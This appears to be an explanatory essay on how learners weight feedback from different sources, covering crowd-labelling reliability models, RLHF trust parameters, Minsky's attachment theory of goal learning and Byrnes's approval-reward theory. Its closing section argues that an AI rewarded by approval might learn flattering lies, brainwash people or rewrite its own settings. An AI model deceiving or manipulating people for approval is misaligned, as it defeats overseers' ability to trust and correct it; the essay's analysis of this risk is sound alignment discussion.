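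Six drawings are far too few to support such a conclusion, and a source with an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent would get an infinite weight. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter prevent infinite weights by adding a fraction of an imaginary answer to each count, which is a mild form of the shrinkage described above.

The full Dawid–Skene model also estimates how common each answer is, and it keeps separate error rates for each true answer. Ipeirotis (2011) gives the example of an online worker who labelled almost every website "G". The worker gave that label to an estimated 99.947 per cent of the sites that were truly G and 99.153 per cent of those that were truly X. Another "G" from this worker therefore multiplies the odds of G by only about 1.008, while a rare "X", if the estimates are taken at face value, multiplies the odds of X by about 16. Likewise,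 if the grandfather who praises every drawing ever frowns at one, the child should give the frown more weight than the praise.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which two annotators assign a word one meaning and a third, more accurate annotator assigns it another. The majority's meaning applies only 20 per cent of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 0.11. If both meanings were equally common, the probability would be 0.34, so the annotators' error rates alone are enough to overturn the majority.

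Items also differ in difficulty. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues added this to the model, so that getting an easy item right raises a source's estimated reliability by less. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. The method matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 78.12 per cent of the photographs, compared with 71.88 per cent for a simple majority vote.

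A learner can combine this approach with test questions by fixing the answers it knows and estimating the rest. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did something similar with two language models that classified code comments. Two classifiers can't form a majority when they disagree, so the study used 400 human labels to set the starting values for each model's error rates.

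All such estimates rest on agreement between sources, which can have causes other than accuracy. In the table, A and B might be two experts or two friends who copied from each other, and the votes would look the same either way. The method also needs most sources to be reasonably reliable, or it may learn wrong answers with high confidence.

Differences in taste cause another problem. In the earlier example of raters split 60 to 40 between short and long answers, a learner that treats one preference as correct will estimate that the minority is usually wrong. If it allows negative weights, it will then count the minority's votes for long answers as evidence for short ones. Huang and colleagues, who use the Dawid–Skene model for language-model training, assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", although they describe it as a statistical summary of differing views rather than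 the one correct answer.

Even a modest filter on raters can change the outcome of value judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The excluded raters may have been careless, in which case the new verdicts are better. But if they were thoughtful people who found the questions hard, the filter has removed their point of view.

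### Reliability in comparisons

The standard RLHF formula can take account of reliability if it gives each source k a trust parameter, α_k:

P(source k prefers x to y) = σ(α_k(R(x) − R(y)))

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a separate parameter α_k for each source, together with the reward model's scores, R(x) and R(y), which all sources share. Setting every α_k to 1 gives the source-blind formula.

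If x scores 1 point higher than y, a source with α_k = 1 prefers x with probability 0.73, and a source with α_k = 2 prefers it with probability 0.88. At α_k = 0 the probability is 0.5 regardless of the scores, so the source chooses at random. At α_k = −1 the probability is 0.27, so the source tends to choose the worse answer.

The parameter also determines how the reward model learns from a choice. Suppose x and y have equal scores and source k picks x. Fitting the formula with α_k = 2 raises R(x) relative to R(y) twice as strongly as with α_k = 1. With α_k = 0 the choice has no effect, and with a negative α_k it raises the rejected answer's score instead.

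This is the log-odds rule in another form. The log-odds that source k picks the better answer are α_k times the gap between the scores. If the gap is 1 point, a source that is right 90 per cent of the time has α_k = 2.20 and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has α_k = 0.41, the same weights as in the first table. Both sources are more accurate when the gap is wider.

Only relative trust is meaningful here, because doubling every α_k and halving every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Reversing the sign of every α_k and every score would also leave them unchanged, but the learner would then prefer the worse answers and distrust the sources that favored the better ones. The learner cannot rule this out from the votes alone, which is another reason these methods need most sources to be reliable.

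### Expertise that varies by subject

Using a single number for each source treats her as equally reliable about everything. Liu, Shi and Sun note that a rater may be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. They describe methods that let the trust parameter depend on the type of prompt, or on facts about the rater such as her background. In the formula, α_k then becomes α_k(s), where s is the subject. Yamagata and colleagues suggest extending their own method similarly, to detect trainers who become unreliable only in certain situations.

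Separate records for each subject need much more data. With ten subjects, each record is on average a tenth as long, and the problem of short records returns. Shrinkage helps here too, since the learner can start each new subject from the source's record in other subjects. Suppose a mother has been right about nine drawings in ten, and her child starts listening to her chess advice as though she had already made nine good suggestions and one bad one. After two good suggestions and three bad ones, the odds that her next suggestion is good are 11 to 4, or 2.75, down from 9. After 20 good and 30 bad, the odds are 29 to 31, so her suggesting a move counts slightly against it. Her comments on drawings keep their full weight throughout.

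How finely to divide the subjects is a matter of judgement. A mother who knows nothing about chess openings may still recognise a careless blunder. If her child keeps one record of her reliability at chess, the child will underrate her on blunders and overrate her on openings. But a separate record for every kind of position would rarely hold enough evidence to judge her by.

### Identity as an index for a track record

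On this view, learners should use the identity of a source only to look up how often that source has been right. If a stranger and a parent have been equally accurate on the same kind of question over equally long records, learners should give their feedback equal weight. If their records differed and were then swapped, learners should swap the weights too, much as the children in Redd and Birnbrauer's experiment changed their responses when the two adults switched roles.

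A source's weight depends on how often its statements are true, not on how much the source knows, so an expert rival who always lies would get a large negative weight. The source's affection for the learner matters only if it affects accuracy. A loving parent may be more accurate because they watch more closely or are less likely to deceive, but affection can also lower accuracy if it makes the parent reluctant to criticise.

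A learner that follows this rule may still favour a parent. Suppose a child's mother has been right 90 times out of 100 and a stranger 9 times out of 10. The child starts with the same 14 right and 6 wrong imaginary answers for each. The mother's verdict is then worth odds of 104/16 = 6.5, and the stranger's about 3.3. The gap comes entirely from the length of their records, and it disappears once the stranger has also been right 90 times out of 100.

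The child might also start with more favourable assumptions about parents than about strangers, since the formula allows different imaginary answers for different sources. That would be reasonable if parents are usually more accurate. Such assumptions also make this position harder to tell apart from one based on attachment, because both predict that a young child will trust her mother more. The two differ as evidence builds up, because weighting by reliability means that a mother who is repeatedly wrong about a subject should lose influence on it, and a stranger who is repeatedly right should gain influence.

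The record can come from other people's experience as well as the learner's own. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that several judges who each misjudge an expert can together produce exactly the right weight if their errors balance. Suppose an expert is right 80 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and her vote should be weighted by the logarithm of those odds. If one judge puts the odds at 2 and another at 8, their weights average to ln 4, which is correct. A child who has never met a piano teacher can therefore reasonably give her a high weight if several other families recommend her.

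All these ways of building a record need something to compare the feedback with, such as a known answer, the learner's own later results or other people's verdicts. That is straightforward when the feedback is about whether a chess move wins. But if a parent's praise makes a child want to become a musician instead of a chess player, it's much less clear what would count as the parent being right.

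## The case for letting only attachment figures change goals

Marvin Minsky proposed that children learn goals differently from methods. They learn methods by finding out what works, whoever is watching, but their high-level goals change when somebody they are attached to praises or censures them. He outlined the idea in *Attachment-Learning*, a short section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), and developed it through the story of a girl called Carol in *Attachments and Goals* (2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*.

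### Carol and the mud

Carol is playing with mud and wants to make a pretend cake the way she has seen her mother do it. She tries to fill a cup with a fork, but the mud slips through. Then she tries a spoon, which works. She has learned a better way to fill a cup, but her goal is still to make the cake.

Now a stranger appears and tells Carol that she is being naughty. Carol is frightened, stops what she is doing and runs to find her mother. Minsky thinks that she learns little about mud from this. She may come to see the place as dangerous and play somewhere safer next time, and too many frights like this might make her less adventurous.

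Carol's mother scolds her for the mess she has made of her clothes and face, and Carol cries with shame. From then on she is less inclined to play with mud anywhere. If her mother had praised her instead, she would have felt proud and been more inclined to play that way again.

In the terms of *The Society of Mind*, the stranger's disapproval taught Carol not to pursue her goal in that kind of situation, while her mother's disapproval taught her that she ought not to have the goal at all.

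### What each event changes

Minsky turns the story into five rules:

| Event | What changes | Carol's case |
|---|---|---|
| A method fails | Methods | She stops filling cups with a fork |
| A method succeeds | Methods | She fills cups with a spoon |
| A stranger scolds | View of the situation | She avoids that place |
| An attachment figure censures | Goals | Playing with mud is worth less to her |
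| An attachment figure praises | Goals | Playing with mud is worth more to her |

A larger reward or a higher learning rate for feedback from Carol's mother could not produce this pattern. It would make Carol avoid the place more strongly after her mother's rebuke than after the stranger's, but she would still be learning about the place.

The rules depend on Minsky's account of wanting, in which a person wants a situation when a process in the mind is working to reduce the differences between it and the present one. Each difference can become a sub-goal. A hungry person with only a can of soup needs a way to open it, then a bowl and a spoon. Success and failure teach people which sub-goals serve the goals they already have, so Carol connects "use spoon" to "fill cup".

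This kind of learning cannot explain a new goal that serves no older one. Some goals, such as eating when hungry, are innate, but a wish to be a musician is not. In an interview with the website Edge, Minsky said his theory began with the problem of building a machine that acquires goals of its own as well as sub-goals. He concluded that values need "some external source of selection". His proposal combined Sigmund Freud's idea that children take their values from the people they are attached to with imprinting, by which a newly hatched gosling learns to follow its parent. Minsky conjectured that an old mechanism for keeping the young close to their parents had also come to set their goals.

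### The AND condition

Minsky calls attachment figures "imprimers", after imprinting. In his diagram, a device raises the child's current goal only if it receives two signals at once, one for praise and one for the recognition of an attachment figure. Engineers call such a device an AND gate. As an algorithm, the theory needs separate stores for methods and goals, and a third for situations to avoid:

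```
methods[g][m]   how well method m works for goal g
danger[s]       how strongly to avoid situation s
goals[g]        how much goal g is worth pursuing
figures         the people the child is attached to

After each event, with current goal g, method m, situation s:

  if m succeeded:                        raise methods[g][m]
  if m failed:                           lower methods[g][m]
  if x scolded and x is not in figures:  raise danger[s]
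  if x scolded and x is in figures:      lower goals[g]
  if x praised and x is in figures:      raise goals[g]
```

No line covers praise from a stranger, so it changes nothing.

Minsky is slightly unclear about the gate's condition. In some places he requires the praise to come from an attachment figure, and in others he only requires an attachment figure to be present. The difference matters if a stranger praises Carol while her mother looks on. Under the looser condition, that praise would raise her goal, so strangers could get past the gate by waiting for a parent to arrive. The algorithm above uses the stricter condition.

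It also assumes that Carol knows which goal her mother means. When her mother complained about dirty clothes, Carol might have concluded that she shouldn't play with mud, that she shouldn't pretend to bake, or that she should wear an apron. The last would be a lesson about methods rather than goals. Minsky discusses a similar problem in ordinary learning. If Carol happens to frown while using the spoon, something has to stop her from learning that frowning helps to fill cups. He offers no solution to either problem.

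Giving a goal a higher value also doesn't help if the child never thinks of it. Minsky concedes that his scheme is incomplete because it doesn't specify what should arouse the new goal or how long the child should pursue it before giving up.

### Whether danger from strangers requires a gate

Minsky's main argument for letting only attachment figures change a child's high-level goals is evolutionary. If strangers could change these goals, they could get her to do anything by making her want to do it. Strangers are less likely than close relatives to care about her welfare, so children with no defence against this influence would have been less likely to survive.

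A gate is one defence, and a low weight for strangers might be another. Minsky gives no numbers, but we can compare the two using the ordinary update rule. Let V be the worth of a goal, between −1 and 1. Suppose Carol's mother always censures the goal (counted as −1) and strangers always praise it (counted as 1). Her mother's remarks have a learning rate of 0.2. The table shows roughly where V settles under three ways of treating strangers: a learning rate of 0.01, the mother's learning rate with praise counted as 0.05 instead of 1, and a gate.

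| Strangers' remarks for each one of the mother's | Low learning rate | Small reward | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.48 | −1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.04 | −1 |
| Strangers only | 1 | 0.05 | No change |

A low learning rate for strangers' remarks doesn't protect Carol if the strangers persist. She comes to value the goal once their remarks outnumber her mother's by more than 20 to 1, and if her mother is gone, 69 remarks move V halfway to 1. Shrinking the reward from strangers works better because they can never push V above 0.05, but they can still wipe out nearly everything her mother taught her.

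Other rules could protect Carol just as well as a gate. For example, she could let strangers move a goal by no more than 0.1 in total from where her attachment figures left it. A thousand compliments would then have no more effect than the first few. Minsky's argument therefore supports a limit on the total influence of strangers, and a gate sets that limit at zero.

If only attachment figures can change goals, a child with cruel parents could not take up a better goal from a kind neighbour unless she first became attached to him. Whether the protection is worth this drawback depends on how often outsiders' goals would harm her, which Minsky doesn't estimate.

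Letting only attachment figures change Carol's goals also leaves strangers some power over what she does. A stranger who scolds her wherever she plays can stop her playing with mud, even if she still wants to. Another could give her sweets for running errands, and she would run them to get the sweets. But these strangers have to keep scolding her or giving her sweets. If they could change her goals, she would keep doing what they wanted without supervision, and the rule prevents that.

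### Wanting the goal or wanting approval

In *Attachments and Goals* (2002), an earlier draft of Minsky's chapter, an imaginary student suggests that the theory may be unnecessary. If Carol already wants her mother's approval, and playing with mud wins it, then playing with mud becomes a sub-goal of getting approval, and ordinary trial and error would explain everything. Minsky does not reply in the draft, and the objection does not appear in the 2005 version. The objection resembles the view of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that approval from admired people is itself an innate reward.

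The two accounts differ on what happens if Carol stops caring what her mother thinks. If tidiness is only a sub-goal of pleasing her mother, Carol should no longer have a reason to be tidy. If she grows up, breaks with her mother and still feels that she ought to be tidy, tidiness has become a goal in its own right. Minsky expects such cases, and writes that people who try to change the values they acquired from attachment figures may end up in conflict with themselves.

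Her mother's absence alone is a weaker test, because in Minsky's theory a child can carry her mother's approval around with her.

### The imagined attachment figure

Older children can predict how a parent would react to something they are thinking of doing, which requires a mental model of the parent. In his 2002 draft, Minsky connects this model to the gate by a second path, so that imagined praise from an absent mother can raise a goal just as real praise does. He suggests that this is what people call conscience. The child might experience it as a sense of right and wrong, or as another person in her mind, such as an imaginary companion.

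The standard update rule gives a child who draws alone no reason to keep drawing carefully. Minsky's child can keep that goal by asking herself what her mother would think. How well this works depends on how accurately she imagines her mother. If she imagines a harsher mother than the real one, she will give up goals that her real mother would have praised.

Minsky also considers what would happen if another part of the child's mind took control of the system through which attachment figures raise and lower her goals. She could then praise herself for goals she chose herself and eventually replace the values she got from her parents, a state he calls being "ethically autonomous". But a child who could approve of whatever she already wanted would lose a check on her goals, and Minsky warns against changing oneself in ways that rule out changing again.

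### Conflicting attachment figures

*Attachment Simplifies*, the section of *The Society of Mind* that follows the scolding example, gives another argument for limiting who can set goals. A child can learn about cause and effect in many ways, but no single person can build a coherent set of values from nothing, so she has to copy an existing model. If she copied fragments from too many adults, they would conflict and many would cancel out. Attachment makes her task easier by restricting her to a few role models.

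This argument supports having few sources, but they need not be attachment figures. A child would also have few sources if she took all her values from two teachers she admired. The reason to choose people who care about her is the danger from strangers.

Letting only attachment figures change goals doesn't resolve disagreements between those figures. If Carol's father praises her for playing with mud as often as her mother censures it, both change the same goal with full force and its value stays near 0. Minsky thinks such a child may find it hard to decide which goals to raise, or may end up with so many ambitions that few develop well. He also sees advantages in having varied models, since everybody eventually has to deal with people who hold different views. He asks whether different attachment figures might serve different goals, much as a child might trust her mother about drawing but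 not about chess. He could find no studies of the long-term effects of having several attachment figures.

### How outsiders acquire the role

A rule that lets only attachment figures change a learner's goals is no safer than those figures are. Minsky takes his account of who becomes an attachment figure from John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who developed attachment theory. Bowlby concluded that children become attached mainly to people who respond to them quickly and interact with them intensely. Feeding and physical care matter less, and children can become attached to others of about their own age. Minsky advises parents to look closely at their children's most attentive friends, and to consider what goals the pupils at a school pursue before choosing it.

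A person can respond quickly to a child and interact with them intensely without meaning well. Badly mistreated children may remain attached to the people who mistreat them, which would let those people keep changing the children's goals. This weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it, because a restriction that usually admits caring relatives could still be better than none.

An adult can deliberately become another person's attachment figure. Minsky describes how cult recruiters take people away from familiar places and persuade them to break off their other attachments, especially to their families. A prophet or other leader can then replace those attachments. Minsky accepts that this allows strangers to reprogram people, but they must first become attachment figures, which takes much more work than giving a compliment.

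Minsky also wonders whether celebrities trigger the same response. Advertisers often find a famous person's approval of a product more effective than evidence that the product is good. A celebrity on television can't respond to each viewer, but Minsky thinks skilled speakers can seem to do so by raising a question in listeners' minds and answering it at the right moment.

In the 2002 draft, an imaginary critic complains that Minsky now sees his theory everywhere, when a celebrity may simply attract attention. Minsky replies that the critic may be right. If anyone who changes a person's goals counts as an attachment figure for that reason, no observation could contradict the theory. Researchers therefore need another way to identify attachment, and the same draft notes that children follow their attachment figures around and protest strongly at separation. Most celebrities would fail that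 test with most of their audience, so if they do change people's goals, that would count against the claim that only attachment figures can.

### Samuel's checkers program

Minsky gives only one example of a machine made worse by learning from the wrong source, the checkers program that his friend Arthur Samuel began at IBM in the 1950s. According to Minsky, the program improved when it played stronger opponents and got worse when it played weaker ones, until Samuel had to turn off its learning. Samuel eventually let it learn only from records of master games. Minsky compares this to parents keeping their children away from people of doubtful character.

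Samuel had tried a milder remedy, closer to giving some feedback less weight than to blocking it entirely. Bad play by opponents often misled his program, so he made it adjust less when a position turned out better than it had estimated than when one turned out worse, because a better result might only mean that the opponent had blundered.

Samuel later trained his program on master games from books. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes a collection of about 250,000 positions from expert play, mostly from drawn games. Where one side won, Samuel used only the winner's moves. The program chose a move in each position, compared it with the book's move, and adjusted how it evaluated positions to agree with the book more often. Samuel said he used books for speed, because the program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about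 one a minute in actual games. The method treated the book's move as the only correct one, although Samuel knew that several moves might be good and that the book was sometimes wrong.

Samuel's program is only loosely comparable to Carol. Its goal was always to win, and it was learning which positions lead to winning, so its teachers changed its methods but not its goal. Samuel also chose masters because they played well, so his program is better evidence for weighting sources by reliability than by attachment.

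Samuel's checkers program also did not reach master level by learning from masters. Minsky's 2002 draft credits it with beating a master-level player in 1962, but the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that this opponent, Robert Nealey, had no tournament results to justify the title. In 1965 the world champion beat the program in all four games they played by mail. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that even players below master level had found the program's weaknesses and led it into positions that it played very badly. He regretted that it had been given only the experts' moves, not their reasons. A program trained on master games also gets little practice at the odd positions that weaker players create, which may be a general drawback of learning from a select few.

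### Minsky's reservations

Minsky raised several doubts himself. His imaginary student admits to being susceptible to compliments, even from people he doesn't respect. Minsky accepts this, replying that people can learn the same thing in different ways, so attachment learning, if it exists, "is only one part of the story". This concession weakens the case if those compliments change the student's goals, since only attachment figures were supposed to be able to do that, but not if they merely please him for a while.

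Minsky also knew of no brain research that had found the machinery. As indirect evidence, he pointed to the harm that children suffer when they lose their attachment figures, and to similar findings in monkeys. In experiments that Bowlby cites, six-month-old rhesus monkeys spent up to six days away from their mothers, and researchers could still detect the effects two years later. These findings show that attachment matters to development, but not that an attachment figure's praise changes what a child wants. Bowlby thought that attachment existed mainly to protect the young from predators. Experiments comparing parents' praise with strangers' would be more direct evidence, but Minsky cites none.

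The 2005 draft ends with a note that the theory is his own and hasn't appeared in psychology books: "These ideas might be right but they also might not."

### Computational and robotic models of attachment

In 2002 Minsky suggested testing his theory by writing programs that embody it and improving the theory when the programs failed. Researchers have since built models of attachment, but the three described here deal with how a child stays close to a caregiver, not with how the child acquires values.

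The robot in *From Imprinting to Adaptation* (Blanchard and Cañamero, 2005) comes nearest to this, because experience changes its target. In the basic experiments, a wheeled robot learned how far to stay from a cardboard box, and then kept that distance by moving forwards or backwards as the box moved. Blanchard and Cañamero then made the learning depend on comfort, which the robot could get from being stroked. Its target became an average of past sensor readings, with those from more comfortable moments counting for more. Suppose the robot has spent equal time 10 centimetres from a person stroking it (comfort 1) and 20 centimetres from a wall (comfort 0.25). Its target is (10 × 1 + 20 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 12 centimetres, whereas a plain average would give 15.

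A caregiver can therefore influence what this robot aims for, although the target is only a distance. The robot responds to the comfort itself, and the model has no mechanism that limits this influence to caregivers, so a stranger who stroked the robot would have the same effect as its usual caregiver.

*A computational perspective on social attachment* (Chumbley and Steinhoff, 2019) describes a simulated child whose single goal is to be near the adult. Some adults reward the child for approaching, some reward it for holding back, and others are always or never available. The child learns which type it is dealing with, but it also has an instinct to approach that grows with each rewarding contact. If the instinct is strong enough, the child keeps approaching adults who punish it for doing so. This may help explain why mistreated children stay attached, but the simulated child's goal never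 changes.

In *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning* (2025), Zhou, Doyle and colleagues placed a simulated infant on a line of ten cells, with its caregiver in the first. Exploring further away earned more reward but carried a greater risk of distress. The caregiver either comforted the infant, punished it, or comforted it only a tenth of the time. Infants that were poor at calming themselves developed habits resembling the attachment styles psychologists describe. Those with a comforting caregiver explored and came back when distressed, while those with a punishing one explored little and stayed away from the caregiver when distressed.

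The reward function was fixed in each simulation, so these infants learned only methods. They also responded to punishment the way Minsky said a child responds to punishment from a stranger. They learned to avoid the place where it happened, and that was wherever the caregiver was. Carol's shame instead made her want to change what she was doing and win her mother back.

To test Minsky's theory, a model would need a store of goals that feedback can alter and a way to recognise who gave the feedback. Researchers could have a caregiver and a stranger praise different activities equally often, then remove both people and see which activities the learner still pursued for their own sake. They could also have the stranger praise a hundred times as often as the caregiver, which would help to show whether a stranger's praise has no effect on the learner's goals or only a small one.

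## The case for making approval from admired people more rewarding

Minsky's imaginary student suspected that Carol might simply want her mother's approval. Steven Byrnes has built a theory of human motivation around a similar idea. He thinks people are born with an "approval reward", which is positive when somebody seems to feel good about them and negative when somebody seems to feel bad. Some people's feelings count for more than others'. The identity of the source therefore changes r, the size of the reward in the update rule, and the theory needs no gate on goals.

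### From another person's feelings to a reward

Byrnes's first version, in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, starts with the value a brain attaches to the thought of a person. In his example, a teenager called Beth adores a pop singer called Alice. The thought of Alice is pleasant to Beth, just as the thought of a favourite chair might be. When Beth imagines Alice thinking about her, an innate drive makes that thought rewarding in proportion to how much Alice seems to like her, and the multiplier grows with Beth's admiration for Alice. If a compliment from Alice is worth 1 to Beth, the same compliment from a singer she admires a quarter as much is worth about 0.25.

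It is harder to explain how a brain could do this. Byrnes places innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have no concept of a pop singer. What Beth knows about Alice is in her cortex, in patterns that she learned after birth and that carry no labels an innate circuit could read. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a route from one to the other and says how sure he is of each part:

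| What happens in Beth's brain | Byrnes's confidence |
|---|---|
| Innate detectors respond to Alice's face and voice | "Rock-solid" |
| Learned predictors let the mere thought of Alice set off the same response | "Rock-solid" |
| Beth's attention leaves her own body for a moment, so any feeling her cortex represents is probably one she associates with Alice | Newer, but he feels "pretty good" about it |
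| A circuit turns Alice's apparent pleasure into a reward for Beth, whose size depends on who Alice is to her | Speculative |
| The circuit responds most when Alice looks at Beth or speaks to her, which is when Alice is thinking about her, so Beth comes to want Alice's approval in particular | Speculative |

These ratings are only Byrnes's opinion, and they are lowest for the parts of the theory that bear on source weighting. He doesn't know which cells mark somebody as a friend or an enemy, though he guesses that they are in the hypothalamus. He cites an experiment in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it, but he adds that the rats might just enjoy hearing a happy squeak.

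Because of the learned predictors, Beth can get some of the reward when Alice is absent by imagining that Alice would be impressed. Byrnes thinks that pride develops from this habit. The imagined approval doesn't have to be realistic. He suspects that people sometimes make drastic changes to their lives to impress idols who wouldn't be impressed.

### Admiration or high stakes

Byrnes has since disowned most of *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, although he is more confident than ever that the reward is innate. What changed is the multiplier. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he argues that a person's approval is rewarding to the extent that dealing with that person feels important, whether or not one admires them. In simplified form:

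r = s × h × p

Suppose the reward from another person's reaction is s × h × p, where p is how pleased they seem and h is how much seems to be at stake, which the body registers as a brief jump in arousal. The sign s is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If h is 0.2 for a friendly neighbour and 1 for an equally friendly boss, the same warm "thank you" (p = 1) is worth 0.2 from the neighbour and 1 from the boss. If the boss were an enemy, her pleasure would be worth −1, and annoying her would be rewarding.

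Byrnes draws his evidence for the change from everyday experience. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. Such cases can't easily separate admiration from high stakes because, as Byrnes points out, admiring somebody gives that person the power to crush one's self-esteem. He still uses "friends and idols" as shorthand for the people whose approval matters most.

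Neither multiplier measures whether the source is right. Byrnes suggests that people have an innate reaction to tall people, who could beat them up, and that this reaction raises arousal. If so, praise from a tall person with poor judgment could be more rewarding than praise from a short expert. The minus sign also has a different purpose from the negative weights in the case for reliability. Those weights reverse the verdicts of a source that is usually wrong, whereas in Byrnes's theory an enemy's praise is unpleasant even if the enemy is an excellent judge.

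### A teenager, her idol and a teacher she dislikes

Suppose Maya, who is fifteen, has written a song. A guitarist she idolises and a music teacher she dislikes both tell her it is good.

On Byrnes's account, both remarks act on Maya in the same way but with different strength. The guitarist's remark gives her a large reward, so she writes more songs and starts to imagine the guitarist's reaction while she works. The effect of the teacher's remark depends on the kind of dislike she feels for him. If she finds him dull, his praise is a small reward. If he is strict and controls her marks, it may be a large one, even though she doesn't admire him. If she sees him as an enemy, it is a negative reward and may put her off the song.

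Minsky would instead ask whether Maya is attached to the guitarist or the teacher. If the guitarist has become an attachment figure, his praise makes writing songs a more important goal for her. The teacher's praise doesn't change her goals, whether he is dull, strict or hateful. Byrnes thinks the source of praise affects how rewarding it is, while Minsky thinks it affects what the praise changes.

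To tell the theories apart, researchers need someone calm to whom Maya is attached, such as her grandmother, and someone exciting to whom she isn't, such as a guitarist who visits her school for a week. As in the proposed test of Minsky's theory with a caregiver and a stranger, each could praise a different new hobby, and Maya would later choose between the hobbies, sure that nobody would find out. Minsky's theory predicts that she will choose her grandmother's hobby, and Byrnes's that she will choose the guitarist's. Researchers would also have to check that the two people differ as intended. They could look for distress at separation, which is a sign of attachment, and measure Maya's pupils, which widen with arousal.

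The hobbies have to be new to Maya because admiration can follow from what a person already likes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. He may take up wine to be like people he admires who love it. Or he may love the taste of wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in being somebody they would approve of. If Maya idolised the guitarist because she already loved writing songs, an observer might credit his praise for a goal she had before they met.

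### How approval could spread norms

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a 2024 draft in the philosophy of science, argues that approval and disapproval spread norms among early humans by acting as reward and punishment. A norm here is only a standard that describes a regularity in behaviour, and nobody needs to put it into words.

The main argument is that learning from other people's approval and disapproval is safer and easier than learning from the consequences of one's actions. Somebody who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating one may die, whereas a scolding only hurts. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique was to blame, but an experienced onlooker can frown at his technique while he is using it. Boyd and Richerson, two leading theorists of cultural evolution, had treated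 reinforcement as a risky and difficult way for individuals to learn alone. The draft argues that it becomes safer and easier when other people supply it. Caring about approval also had a direct benefit, because people who frequently moved camp could own very little, and a good reputation might be their most valuable asset.

This argument works without source weighting as long as the people who approve and disapprove have roughly the same interests as the learner. The draft asks how a novice can know that a farmer means to teach and not to deceive. Its answer draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that human ancestors were cooperating by about 1.8 million years ago. When they hunted together, everybody could see who took too much meat, and weapons made bullying dangerous. Parents had good reason to teach their children to share, because a greedy adult might be left out of the next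 hunt. A child who gave everyone's reactions equal weight could do well in such a group, but in a larger group with conflicting interests she would pick up the norms of whoever praised her most.

Approval may even teach people how to weight sources. The draft suggests that rules about whom to consult are norms, which people pass on by approving of those who follow them. Its example is the Kantu farmers of Kalimantan, in Borneo, who let the behaviour of birds decide where they sow. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks this helps them because it makes the choice random. Farmers who rely on their own judgement may sow on land that has just flooded because they wrongly believe a second flood is unlikely. Neighbours' approval could keep the custom going even if nobody knew why it worked, but it could sustain a useless custom in the same way.

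The draft's explanation of why approval is rewarding differs from Byrnes's. According to the draft, babies may learn to value approval. A pleased caregiver tends to bring food, warmth and touch, while an upset one may be loud and frightening, so the baby comes to value the caregiver's pleasure for its own sake. Caregivers' approval would then start with extra weight simply because the baby learned from them first.

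In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes argues that approval must be innately rewarding because the desire for it appears early in life and people can't switch it off, even when approval brings them nothing else. He also thinks value learned by association fades. If Alice skateboards, Beth may briefly warm to skateboarding, but her brain will learn that skateboarding by herself doesn't bring Alice any closer. By the same reasoning, a learned taste for approval should fade in adults who no longer depend on caregivers. That is hard to check because approval still brings adults jobs, friends and favours.

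### Whether to build approval reward into an AI

Byrnes studies these drives because he wants to know what should motivate a future AI that learns as a brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he worries that an AI rewarded only for human happiness might strap everybody to tables and give them heroin. If it also wanted approval, it might learn to respect people's preferences, follow their norms and take pride in doing so. Its motives would track the judgement of people it respected and could change as those people learned more. Unlike parents, who can't control whom their teenagers admire, designers could choose whose approval the AI wanted by giving it software that recognises particular people on video.

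Approval reward also differs from RLHF, in which all feedback comes from outside the model. Approval reward would depend on what the AI believes a person feels, or would feel, so it could guide the AI when nobody was watching.

One objection is that approval can motivate an AI only if the AI already values the person who gives it. The four-year-old's admiration didn't move Byrnes's son, and an AI far more capable than people might be just as indifferent to human admiration. Copying the human mechanism faithfully could make this worse. In people, h depends partly on whether the other person can greatly affect their lives, so an AI that worked the same way would care less about human approval as it became more powerful.

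Designers would therefore have to set the multiplier themselves. Byrnes considers fixing its sign so that the AI never sees anybody as an enemy, and tuning the AI's detectors to respond to humans. The detectors could still go wrong, and the AI might ignore people's feelings or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also be able to rewrite its own settings. Byrnes expects that it wouldn't want to, but admits that he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

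Deceit is a more serious danger. Suppose Hugh's approval rewards the AI, and the AI has pleased him in 100 conversations. In 80 it told him the truth, and in 20 it told him flattering lies that he believed. Honesty preceded the reward 80 times, but seeming honest preceded it all 100 times, so seeming honest predicts the reward better. Byrnes makes this argument without the numbers, and adds that seeming honest is probably easier to learn than honesty because how the AI comes across affects Hugh's immediate reaction.

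Giving Hugh's approval more weight doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes fooling him more rewarding. Choosing someone wiser helps only until the AI learns to fool that person too. Making the AI wait for a considered opinion doesn't help either. Byrnes expects that an AI will flatter people if it wants their immediate approval and brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval.

Byrnes argues both sides of this in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that approval keeps people honest because they might get caught. When Byrnes himself is tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out. A superhuman AI could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would stop it from lying.

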